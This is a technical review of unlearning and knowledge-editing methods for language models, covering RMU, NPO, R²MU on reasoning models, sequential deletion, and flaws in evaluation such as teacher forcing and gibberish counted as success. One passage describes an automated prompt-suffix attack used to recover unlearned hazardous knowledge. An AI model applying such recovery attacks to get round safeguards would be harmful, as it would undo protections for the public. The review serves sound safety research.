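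RMU's forget loss has a minimum, unlike the objective in gradient ascent. It reaches zero when every hazardous token has the hidden state c·u, and it then stops changing the weights. But c·u is a random vector that doesn't represent any particular answer, so RMU, like gradient ascent, doesn't specify what the model should say instead.

### Why gibberish is an expected result of RMU

Suppose two hazardous questions produce the hidden states (2, 1) and (−1, 3) before training, and that c·u is (4, 5). After successful training, both questions produce hidden states very close to (4, 5). The later layers then receive almost the same input for both, so they have too little information to distinguish the questions or answer them.

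The same happens to every token in a question and its reply. To write a sentence, a model has to choose each word based on the words before it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) shows that if all hidden states lie close to c·u, the scores for the next token hardly depend on the earlier tokens.

They also argue that this makes the model unsure of every token. To check, they gave 3,260 WMDP questions to the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B before and after RMU and recorded the highest token score at each of the first 30 positions in its replies. These scores were generally lower after RMU, which fits the argument. One step of the theory is weaker because it treats u as if u varied at random, although RMU fixes u before training begins.

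As the previous section described, edits can accidentally send later layers hidden states unlike any they received in training. The unlearning method RMU is designed to do this. Li and colleagues based it on their finding that increasing the norm of hidden states in the earlier layers makes it difficult for later layers to process hazardous text.

The outputs are what one would expect from this design. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis of the released Zephyr model, reports gibberish in reply to hazardous instructions. Li and colleagues saw the same with Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model, when they tried to recover the knowledge with an automated attack that searches for a string to add to the prompt. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, but the RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. The test used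 only one prompt about biology and one about cybersecurity, too few to measure a success rate.

### What RMU costs

Li and colleagues removed knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from the model. They left chemistry in because they doubted that the benefit of removing it would justify the loss of general ability. They measured the removal with WMDP, which has four possible answers for each question, so guessing scores 25%. To check whether the rest of the model still worked, they used MMLU, which tests general knowledge with questions of the same form, and MT-Bench, which scores the quality of conversations.

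| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

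RMU brought scores on the hazardous-knowledge questions close to chance and reduced MMLU by only one or two points. LLMU, an older method that combines gradient ascent with other losses, removed little of the hazardous knowledge and left the model almost unable to hold a conversation. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) also found that RMU generally preserved more ability than LLMU while unlearning as much or more.

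LLMU is a weak baseline because it hardly worked on this task. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* offers a fairer comparison, in which several methods brought Zephyr's WMDP scores to 30% or below. The model's MMLU score fell from 58% to 55% with RMU, but to 44% with NPO and 43% with gradient ascent, even though all three included a retain loss. A method that produces gibberish on hazardous questions can therefore do less damage elsewhere.

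The remaining damage is concentrated near the forgotten topics. Scores for college biology and college computer science held up, but those for virology and computer security dropped sharply. Li and colleagues point out that these subjects include introductory knowledge that RMU should have preserved. The retain set probably contributed to the loss, because it was general Wikipedia text and gave virology little protection. The team had also prepared retain sets for biology and cybersecurity, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Training on material close to the forgotten topics could teach the model the same knowledge again.

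*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the unlearning method RMU, which pushes the whole hidden state towards one random vector regardless of which features carry the hazardous knowledge. This also damages harmless knowledge that shares those features.

Dang and colleagues found that a larger c, the length of the target, removed more hazardous knowledge but also significantly lowered MMLU scores. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr but failed at layers 11 to 31, where the hidden states for hazardous text were already longer than 6.5. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, makes the target longer wherever the original hidden state is longer, and it worked at most layers. At layer 7, the model scored 23.7% on hazardous biology after Adaptive RMU, compared with 28.8% after RMU, but its MMLU score was also lower, at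 55.0% compared with 56.8%.

Gibberish also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct WMDP answers from the unlearned models' hidden states, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But the researchers accept that RMU may obscure the knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

### When deletion requests keep coming

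The experiments so far each unlearned everything at once. A company that has to delete users' data would receive requests one after another. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a blogging site that has trained a model on posts by its users, some of whom later close their accounts.

They describe two ways the damage builds up. In "accumulative decline", each deletion removes some of the model's general ability, and the losses add up as they do in sequential editing. In "cascading degradation", an earlier deletion also weakens the model's memory of data it hasn't yet been asked to forget. If the engineer later deletes that data, the usual amount of training is too much.

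An earlier deletion can make a later one change the weights more, because each step of gradient ascent in the two-answer model is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the answer being deleted. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to an answer from a second user's posts. The first step of deleting it would be 0.1 times the step size. If an earlier deletion has already reduced that probability to 0.5, the first step is five times as large, although less remains to forget. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove for a logistic model that unlearning one dataset makes the weights move further when the engineer then unlearns a second, similar dataset for the same number of steps.

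The proof concerns plain gradient ascent, and NPO's shrinking multiplier should help. But NPO measures r against a reference model. If the engineer uses the current model as the reference for each new request, r resets to 1, and training starts at full strength on data the model has already partly forgotten.

The researchers used NPO with a retain loss to delete five separate parts of TOFU in sequence. Before each later deletion, the model's probabilities for the data about to be deleted had already fallen substantially. The researchers compared each deletion with the same deletion in a fresh copy of the model, at matched levels of forgetting. The sequential deletions reduced general ability more, and the gap widened as the series went on.

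Matching the amount of forgetting makes this a fair comparison of total damage, but it is weaker evidence for cascading degradation in particular, because a model that has already been through several deletions may be more fragile for other reasons. In longer tests, some of the methods the researchers compared destroyed all of the model's general ability. Their own method, which uses softer training targets for half-forgotten data and is designed to change different weights for each request, preserved more than 95% of it.

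### Which objective leads to which failure?

| Training objective | Likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Repetition or gibberish, with a rapid loss of general ability | Strong for models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* both observed it on TOFU, and the loss has no lowest value. |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | The same collapse, or a lasting loss of general ability | Good. Zhang and colleagues saw forgetting improve briefly and then fail. In the later tests, the models' general scores fell by 0.11 to 0.23 when they had to forget 10 or 20 authors. |
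| NPO | A fluent false answer, or a paraphrase that still contains the fact | Good on TOFU. Zhang and colleagues report false answers, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* finds more paraphrases than in a retrained model. |
| NPO with a retain loss, repeated for each new request | A growing loss of general ability | Moderate. Wuerkaixi and colleagues measured it over five deletions, but their proof covers only gradient ascent in a simple model. |
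| RMU | Gibberish on hazardous questions, and lost knowledge of neighbouring subjects | Good. The forget loss makes gibberish likely, and Li and colleagues report both effects. Dang and colleagues measured less confident outputs. |

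## What happens to step-by-step reasoning?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so it has many more chances to go wrong than a model that picks one of four options. Its trace can also contain facts that its final answer leaves out. Experiments on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters have found both problems. The effect on general reasoning depends heavily on the method. Some methods reduce mathematics scores to zero, while others barely change them.

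### Why long traces can expose hidden damage

Suppose that a model makes an error in each step with probability e, and that the errors are independent. The probability that a chain of n steps contains no error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, about 61% of 50-step chains have no errors, compared with only about 8% at an error rate of 5%. A test of single steps would give scores of 99% and 95%, a difference an engineer might well accept.

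Errors in real reasoning chains aren't independent. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "alternatively" and then correct an earlier step, which makes long chains more reliable than the formula suggests. But one bad step can also make the next one more likely to be wrong. The calculation shows how length can magnify small errors, but it can't predict a model's score.

### Forgotten facts in the trace

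*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. RMU pushes a model's hidden states for hazardous text towards a random vector. DeepSeek made both reasoning models by training existing models to reason like its larger R1 model.

RMU worked if judged only by final answers. Accuracy on the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, fell from 61.8% to 30.7% in the Llama model and from 75.7% to 30.6% in the Qwen model.

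The researchers then had another language model, o3-mini, read the traces. They counted a trace as a leak if it gave relevant facts, correctly ruled out an option or supported the right answer. RMU reduced the share of traces that leaked from 72.5% to 19.7% for the Llama model and from 86.5% to 31.2% for the Qwen model. Some of the traces that still leaked may have contained only background knowledge, but others revealed the answer. In one published example, the trace concludes that option B is correct, but the final answer is A.

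Two simpler remedies hardly helped. One was to start the reply with an empty trace so that the model would skip its reasoning. The model reasoned in the text that followed instead, and 18.9% of the Llama model's traces still leaked. The other was to train the model to avoid words such as "wait" and "but", which often link the steps of a trace. This left the leak rate at 19.6% and lowered the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, from 86.4% to 80.0%.

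### What R²MU adds

Wang and colleagues therefore extended RMU with two more losses and called the result R²MU (Reasoning-aware Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). To build the first loss, they split each forget-set text into segments and have the model write a trace about each one. Training then pushes the hidden states of these traces towards RMU's random target:

Unthinking loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget-set traces

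The other loss protects ordinary reasoning. It uses worked solutions from LIMO, a dataset of mathematics problems, and keeps their hidden states close to those of the original model:

Reasoning loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the mathematical traces

The symbols mean the same as in RMU's losses, and the full objective is

RMU's losses + α × unthinking loss + β × reasoning loss

where α and β set the strength of each addition. The reasoning loss doesn't teach the model to solve problems. It only discourages changes to how the model represents solutions.

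The next table compares the original models with three versions of the method. AIME 2024 is a high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions with four options each. Lower is better in the first two columns of results, and higher is better in the rest.

| Model and method | Leaking traces | WMDP answers | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
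| Llama 8B, original | 72.5% | 61.8% | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama 8B, RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 8B, R²MU without the reasoning loss | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 8B, R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 14B, original | 86.5% | 75.7% | 53.3% | 93.8% | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen 14B, RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.9% | 40.5% | 68.2% |
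| Qwen 14B, R²MU without the reasoning loss | 0.8% | 31.0% | 6.7% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 14B, R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 50.0% | 91.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% |

Without the reasoning loss term, the Llama model solved no MATH-500 problems, yet its MMLU score was almost the same as after RMU. An engineer who checked only MMLU would have missed this failure. The model also scored zero on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25%, so it probably failed to give answers that could be graded, rather than choosing wrong options.

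A likely reason is that traces about viruses and traces about algebra share much of their wording, such as "Okay, so I need to figure out". The unthinking loss also pushes the hidden states of these shared phrases towards the random target. RMU's own retain set can't prevent this because it contains only encyclopedia text, not traces. Raising β from 0.25 to 1 increased the Llama model's MATH-500 score from 40.0% to 84.2%, which fits this explanation.

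Wang and colleagues also tried NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, on the Qwen model. The model's accuracy fell to zero on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The paper gives training settings for RMU and R²MU but not for NPO, so it is unclear whether a shorter NPO run would have preserved some ability.

The full version of R²MU kept reasoning scores close to the original model's, but the test favours it because the reasoning loss protects mathematics and two of the three reasoning benchmarks are mathematical. The GPQA Diamond scores suggest that the protection extends to science questions. However, MMLU scores stayed about 7 points below the original in the Llama model and 5 points below in the Qwen model, so the reasoning loss did not recover the general knowledge that RMU removes. Small differences on AIME 2024 mean little because it has only 30 problems, and R²MU's lead over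 RMU in the Llama model is about two problems.

The researchers also used R²MU to make the models respond more safely to harmful requests. In the Llama model, the average share of safe responses across three tests rose from 51.7% to 84.0% after R²MU, compared with 63.6% after RMU. The model's average reasoning score stayed about the same after R²MU. The researchers used an automatic classifier to label responses as safe or unsafe. Gibberish could be labeled safe because it contains nothing harmful, so these rates don't show how many of the safe responses were clear refusals.

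The WMDP experiment has the same ambiguity. Both published R²MU traces are incoherent strings of "wait", "no" and "I think". The judging instructions put repetitive text in the same category as irrelevant text, so traces like these count as successes.

### The same method on open questions

In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) tested R²MU on questions that need a written answer. They used the same Llama reasoning model after training it on R-TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, with a reasoning trace for each question. The model had to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled each final answer as a leak, a false answer, a refusal or a collapse.

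None of the answers leaked after R²MU, but 95%, 100% and 99.3% of them collapsed. One trace consisted almost entirely of punctuation, including a thousand repeated full stops. The model never produced the marker that ends a trace, so it never began its answer.

R²MU also damaged answers to questions outside the forget set. Maccoby and Wang calculated a utility score from questions about real authors, facts about the world and the invented authors that the model was not meant to forget. The score combines several measures of how closely the answers match the expected ones with a measure that penalises repetitive text. It was 0.787 before unlearning and fell to 0.585, 0.566 and 0.549 as the number of forgotten authors rose, a loss of 26% to 30%. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model with 20 authors to forget, utility fell from 0.652 to 0.381.

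The comparison may be somewhat unfair to R²MU. Maccoby and Wang propose a rival method, which leaves the weights unchanged, and they ran R²MU with the settings its paper recommends for other data. For the older unlearning methods, they kept the last round of training at which utility was at least 0.6, but all three R²MU versions of the Llama model finished below that level. Weaker settings might have caused less damage, but they might also have left more leaks.

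The collapse label can also mislead, because the judge saw only the final answer and treated an empty one as a collapse. A sensible trace that ran out of space would therefore get the same label as gibberish. Responses had a fixed maximum length, which the paper doesn't report. Running out of space probably explains few of R²MU's collapses, because the published traces are loops and a higher limit would only have made them longer. The choice of judge also seems to matter little, since GPT-4o gave the same label to 94 of 100 answers drawn from six methods.

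### What the collapse rates count

The published rates for false answers, refusals and collapses are calculated only from the responses that don't leak. For R²MU this makes almost no difference, but for a method that leaks a lot, it can make a rare failure look common.

Take gradient ascent on the smallest forget set. Its published collapse rate is 46.7%, but only 37.5% of its 40 responses, or 15, did not leak. Of those 15, 8 contained false answers and 7 collapsed. The share of all responses that collapsed is therefore

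0.375 × 0.467 = 0.175

or 17.5%. The next table converts the published rates for the Llama model into numbers of responses. "Refusal training" means fine-tuning the model on traces that end in "I don't know".

| Method | Authors to forget | Leaks | False answers | Refusals | Collapses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2 | 25 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 40 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 151 | 46 | 0 | 3 | 200 |
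| Gradient ascent | 20 | 324 | 72 | 1 | 3 | 400 |
| Refusal training | 2 | 13 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Refusal training | 10 | 136 | 25 | 8 | 31 | 200 |
| Refusal training | 20 | 334 | 26 | 28 | 12 | 400 |
| R²MU | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 38 | 40 |
| R²MU | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| R²MU | 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 397 | 400 |

Gradient ascent seems surprisingly mild here, given that it destroyed other models in the TOFU experiments. Utility stayed between 0.757 and 0.770, but the model also forgot very little. When it had to forget 20 authors, 81% of its answers still leaked. The researchers had stopped the training before it did much damage, so it didn't remove much information either.

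Refusal training gave the model a coherent reply to learn, but 31 of its 200 answers about 10 authors still collapsed. That is 15.5% of all responses. The published rate of 48.4% counts the same collapses as a share of only some responses. The model refused 20 of 40 questions on the smallest forget set, but only 28 of 400 on the largest.

The table may understate how much gibberish the leaking methods produced. The judge had to label an answer as a leak if any part of it stated the forgotten fact, even if the rest was one word repeated over and over.

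### Do the two evaluations conflict?

Both evaluations of R²MU show incoherent reasoning traces on forget-set questions, but Wang and colleagues count these traces as successful forgetting, while Maccoby and Wang count them as failures.

The question format also affects how easy the problem is to notice. In the multiple-choice examples, the model still ends with a letter after a meaningless trace, and that letter can be right by chance. An open question, such as where an author was born, gives the model no list of options to guess from. If the trace never ends, the user gets no answer, and the software keeps generating tokens until it reaches the limit.

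The papers also tested different abilities outside the forget set. Wang and colleagues tested mathematics, which R²MU explicitly protects, while Maccoby and Wang tested biographies and general facts, which it does not protect. A model could therefore solve algebra problems and still produce only punctuation when a user asks about Maren Tilvik.

How far the collapse spreads is unclear. The utility score averages over remaining authors, real authors and world facts, so it doesn't show where utility falls most. Biographies of the remaining authors closely resemble the forgotten ones and may account for most of the drop. Running MATH-500 on the models that forgot invented authors would show whether the reasoning loss still protects their mathematical ability. Applying the four labels to answers about the remaining authors would show whether the reasoning traces for those answers collapse too.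 Both evaluations used text-only models, so they aren't evidence about models that reason about images.

### Factual edits and mathematical reasoning

Knowledge editing can also destroy reasoning, even when no edit targets it. Ren and colleagues applied 10 and then 100 factual edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and tested it on eight benchmarks, five of which are in the table. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The editing method RECT, like ROME, finds where a fact is stored and rewrites the weights there.

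| Method | Edits | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 36.4% | 83.2% | 28.8% | 87.8% | 46.1% |
| ROME | 10 | 31.0% | 82.2% | 18.7% | 85.2% | 43.3% |
| ROME | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RECT | 10 | 33.0% | 83.6% | 20.2% | 86.3% | 44.7% |
| RECT | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 10 | 36.6% | 85.2% | 25.8% | 88.0% | 45.5% |
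| AlphaEdit | 100 | 35.3% | 81.4% | 24.8% | 88.1% | 45.8% |
| MEND | 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ren and colleagues describe the zeros as a collapse of reasoning ability, by which they mean accuracy. The scores don't show what the reasoning traces looked like. A model that wrote fluent but mistaken traces should still get about a quarter of the ARC-Challenge questions right by chance, so a score of zero suggests that this model no longer gave readable answers.

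After 10 ROME edits, the MATH-500 score had fallen by only one point, which doesn't support the idea that long reasoning always fails first. If each solution had 50 steps and errors were independent, that loss would correspond to an extra error rate of about 0.02% per step. The score collapsed somewhere between 10 and 100 edits, the same range in which ROME's factual edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stopped working. The model's GPQA Diamond score was already below chance after 10 ROME edits, which may have been an early sign of the collapse.

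RECT's loss after 10 edits was probably smaller than the published 8.4-point drop in its average across five mathematics benchmarks. The published score for one of them, AMC, is identical to the score for AIME 2024 (33.02), which looks like a copying error. Without AMC, the average drops by about 1.6 points.

AlphaEdit kept the average mathematics score within 0.4 points of the original after 100 edits. The benchmarks were not run after more edits, so its effect on reasoning over a longer series is unknown. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's factual reliability began to fall noticeably only after several hundred edits.

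A limit on output length can't explain the zeros by itself. The paper gives a limit of 1,024 tokens for questions about the edited facts but doesn't state one for the benchmarks. Whatever the benchmark limit was, the unedited model solved 83% of the MATH-500 problems under it, and the model edited with AlphaEdit did about as well. The other edited models may have repeated themselves until they reached the limit, but the edits would then have caused the repetition. Test settings affect absolute scores, though. The unedited model scored 28.8% on GPQA Diamond here and 38.9% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so comparisons are safest within one study.

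### Traces that abandon the new fact

A model that keeps its mathematical ability after an edit may still fail to use the new fact when it reasons. After single AlphaEdit edits on ZsRE, the reasoning model gave the new answer to 43% of the edited questions, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With ROME, the figures were 36% and 80%. MEND, however, worked better on the reasoning model (36% against 18%).

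A trace cut off by the 1,024-token limit has no final answer, so the limit may have lowered these scores. It was probably not the main cause of the low scores, because the same model answered 85% of the questions correctly when Ren and colleagues retrieved the facts and put them in the prompt.

Four published traces suggest another cause. In each one the model begins with some form of the new answer and then abandons it.

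- **The father of Eteocles.** The edit gave the answer as Dagobert. The trace begins with "Dagobert?", then rejects him and settles on Clovis I, whom it describes as the father of Eteocles and three other sons.
- **The spouse of Atreus.** The new answer was Darius III. The trace first repeats it, then recalls that Atreus was a Greek king and claims to have checked historical records. The final answer says that there is no verified spouse.
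- **The constellation of the star Tau Herculis.** The new answer was Hornax. The trace calls Hornax the Latin name for the constellation Hercules, then decides that it is the name of the star, and finally answers "Hercules".
- **The child of a well-known musician.** The trace turns the new name into a film character whom the musician supposedly played. It then rewrites the user's question so that it is about the film.

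Ren and colleagues say that the model's reasoning often leads it back to outdated knowledge. The Tau Herculis trace fits that description, because Hercules was the correct answer before the edit. The Eteocles trace doesn't, because its answer, Dagobert, was neither the old fact nor the new one. Eteocles is a figure from Greek myth, while Clovis I was a Frankish king and Dagobert is also the name of Frankish kings. The edit may therefore have moved the model's representation of Eteocles towards Frankish history without making the model give the specific new answer.

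A test that checked only the first few tokens could have counted all four edits as successes. The longer trace gave the model room to state other facts about the subject that the edit had not changed. If an engineer changed Tilvik's birthplace from Tartu to Turku, a trace might begin with Turku, mention her childhood in Estonia and end with Tartu.

Longer reasoning doesn't always undermine an edit. After single ROME edits, the reasoning model answered 18% of the questions that required an inference from the new fact, compared with 9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The figures were 15% and 12% for MEND, and 9% and 10% for AlphaEdit. Writing out the steps may help a model use a new fact, as long as the model doesn't abandon that fact while reasoning.

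The four traces are selected examples, and Ren and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurs. The edits also inserted false claims, such as "Darius III was the spouse of Atreus", which a model could rightly reject after comparing them with other facts it learned. A true correction would usually conflict with fewer of those facts, so the model might stick to it more often through a long trace. Testing this would require editing models to correct real errors and scoring their full traces as well as their final answers.

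## How is the damage measured, and what do the tests miss?

Most tests of an edited model compare a short answer with the expected one. A model can pass such a test and still be unable to finish a sentence, and a model that writes only full stops can get a perfect score on a test of whether it has forgotten something. Engineers therefore need several measures, including at least one that examines text the model wrote on its own.

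The table uses the edit that moves Maren Tilvik's birthplace from Tartu to Turku.

| Test | What it can detect | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success (reliability) | The model doesn't give the new answer | It writes "Turku", then repeats the word until it runs out of space |
| Paraphrases (generalization) | The new answer depends on the exact wording | It answers "Turku" to every question about Tilvik |
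| Locality | Changed answers to a sample of unrelated questions | Damage to anything outside the sample |
| Portability | The model can't use the new fact in an inference | Lost arithmetic |
| Perplexity | Ordinary human text has become improbable | A fluent false statement |
| Token or n-gram entropy | Repetition | Gibberish that never repeats itself |
| Overlap with a reference answer | Text unlike the expected answer | The expected sentence with the wrong city in it |
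| Entailment | A contradiction of the reference answer | "Tilvik was born in a city", which is true but useless |
| Task accuracy | Lost skill at mathematics, reading and so on | Broken prose, if the model only has to pick an option |
| Judgement by people or another model | Errors of meaning that formulas overlook | Anything the rating scale leaves out |

### Counting correct answers

Reliability, generalization, locality and portability share one formula:

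score = number of answers that match the expected answer / number of questions

Only the questions and the expected answers differ. Ren and colleagues define the expected answer for locality as the original model's output, whether or not it was correct, but they used the true answer in their experiments.

Measured locality depends heavily on which unrelated questions the engineer asks. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* compares two single edits to GPT-2 XL. One changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft, and the other moved the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto. The unedited model scored 70.8% on PIQA, where guessing scores 50%.

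| Edit | Locality | Similarity to reference texts | n-gram entropy | Perplexity | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 1 | 69.08 | 612.29 | 6,274.74 | 54.6% |
| Vanderbilt University | 0 | 43.65 | 642.65 | 68.38 | 70.8% |

The Motion edit ruined the model but got a perfect locality score, while the Vanderbilt edit did no visible harm and scored zero. The ruined model also scored higher on similarity to reference texts, and entropy differed by only 5% between the two models. Of the measures that don't require a benchmark, only perplexity clearly separated them.

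### Measuring the text itself

An n-gram is a run of n successive words. Its entropy measures how varied these runs are:

H = −(the sum of p log₂ p)

where p is the share of the text's n-grams that each different one makes up. The text "in in in in in" contains only one two-word run, so H = 0. Nine different nonsense words contain eight different pairs, each with a share of 1/8, so H = 3. That is the highest possible value for nine words, and normal prose of the same length can't beat it. Low entropy is a good sign of repetition, but high entropy doesn't show that the text means anything.

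To measure overlap, researchers often use ROUGE-L recall:

ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest shared sequence / words in the reference

The shared words must appear in the same order but need not be adjacent. If the reference is "Maren Tilvik was born in Turku", the wrong answer "Maren Tilvik was born in Tartu" scores 5/6, or 0.83, while the correct answer "Turku" scores 1/6, or 0.17. Cosine similarity compares vectors that a separate model calculates for the two texts. It penalizes rewording less, but two sentences that differ only in the city will usually still have similar vectors.

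Entailment tests use another model to estimate the probability that one text follows from another. Maccoby and Wang check whether the output follows from the reference, not the reverse, so a vague answer passes, while a correct answer that adds a true detail may score lower.

None of these formulas reveals whether the model would give the same answer twice. For that, Gu, Zhang and colleagues use their test with reworded questions. They turn every answer into a vector and calculate

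U = (A + E) / 2

- A is the average distance between an answer and the centre of the answers to the same wording.
- E is the average distance between the centres for different wordings.

They report the change in U after an edit as a share of its original value. A rise suggests the fact has become unstable. But U is near zero for a model that gives the same false answer every time or always repeats the same word.

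### How teacher forcing helps the model

Many editing papers measure edit success with teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains the procedure. The software appends the reference answer to the question and runs the model once over the whole text. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones itself. The usual score, the match ratio, is the share of these predictions that are correct.

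Suppose a test asks who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and each word of the answer, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", is one token. A model that would answer "Albert Einstein" on its own gets the first token wrong. The test then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to guess, so the model scores two-thirds even though a user would have read the wrong name.

The match ratio also gives credit for incomplete answers. If a model predicts each token with 90% accuracy and its errors are independent, its match ratio is 90%. The probability that it writes a five-token answer without a mistake is

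0.9⁵ = 0.59

For a 20-token answer the figure is 12%.

A model that always chooses its most probable token and gets every token right under teacher forcing would write the same answer alone. Teacher forcing makes a difference only after the first error, when a model writing alone has to continue from its own mistake. Counting only fully correct answers would therefore remove this part of the inflation. The model would still get help with length, because the test ends where the reference answer ends and the model never has to stop by itself.

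Perplexity has a similar limitation. Engineers calculate it on human writing, so the model predicts each word from sensible earlier text rather than from its own errors.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free writing a core measure for this reason. It notes that, after aggressive changes to the weights, existing methods often do well under teacher forcing but much worse without it.

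### What happens when the model writes alone

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the usual tests inflate the results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing datasets, which include real Google searches and trivia. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, starting each edit from a fresh copy of the model. For QAEdit, they used only questions that the model had answered wrongly before editing.

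The six methods were MEMIT, MEND, WISE, the repaired version of ROME, FT-M and GRACE. FT-M fine-tunes the model on the words of the new answer, and GRACE stores corrections outside the original weights. The researchers could not run MEND on Llama-3-8b.

They scored every edit in two ways. In the usual test, they gave the model only the question, used teacher forcing, cut the output to the length of the reference answer and calculated the match ratio. In the realistic test, they put an instruction before the question, let the model write until it produced a stop signal, such as a full stop or a line break, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answer. The table gives averages over all models and methods.

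| Dataset | Reliability, usual test | Reliability, realistic test | Paraphrases, usual test | Paraphrases, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 77.9% | 35.1% |

The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is the QAEdit average for Llama-2-7b-chat alone. Scores also fell sharply on the two older datasets, so harder questions can't explain most of the drop.

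To find the cause, Yang and colleagues varied parts of the test on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results are arranged here so that each row adds one change to those in the rows above it.

| Change to the test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual test) | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| The model reads its own earlier tokens | 100.0% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
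| GPT-4o-mini replaces the match ratio | 100.0% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| The model has to stop by itself | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

On bare questions, the cut-off matters far more than teacher forcing, which the paper's abstract stresses. Models often gave the right answer and then spoiled it by continuing. One wrote Röntgen's name over and over, and another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Teacher forcing mattered more when the question came with an instruction. Removing it then lowered the match ratio from 93.0% to 85.1% for ROME and from 83.8% to 59.2% for WISE.

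Some of the drop in scores may not come from the edits. The paper doesn't report how often the unedited Llama-3-8b adds repeated or false words to a correct answer, and adding an instruction raised the scores of every method except GRACE. The judge was also instructed to mark a repeated correct answer as wrong. A better comparison would apply the same test to questions the unedited model already answers correctly.

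Tests that let the model write freely also showed some damage to unrelated answers. After single QAEdit edits with FT-M, Llama-3-8b had a locality score of 91.7% on the usual test and 61.0% on the realistic one. Most other methods scored near 90% or higher on both.

When the researchers then made 1,000 edits in sequence, average reliability on QAEdit fell to 9.3%. The paper describes this average as excluding FT-M, but its published scores give 9.3% with FT-M and about 3% without it. FT-M averaged 40.5%, though its locality on Llama-3-8b fell to 0.4%. GRACE's corrections rarely took effect, so it had perfect locality but only about 2% reliability. Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best when it inserted everything at once, but no batch size tried on Llama-3-8b brought any method to 30% at 1,000 edits.

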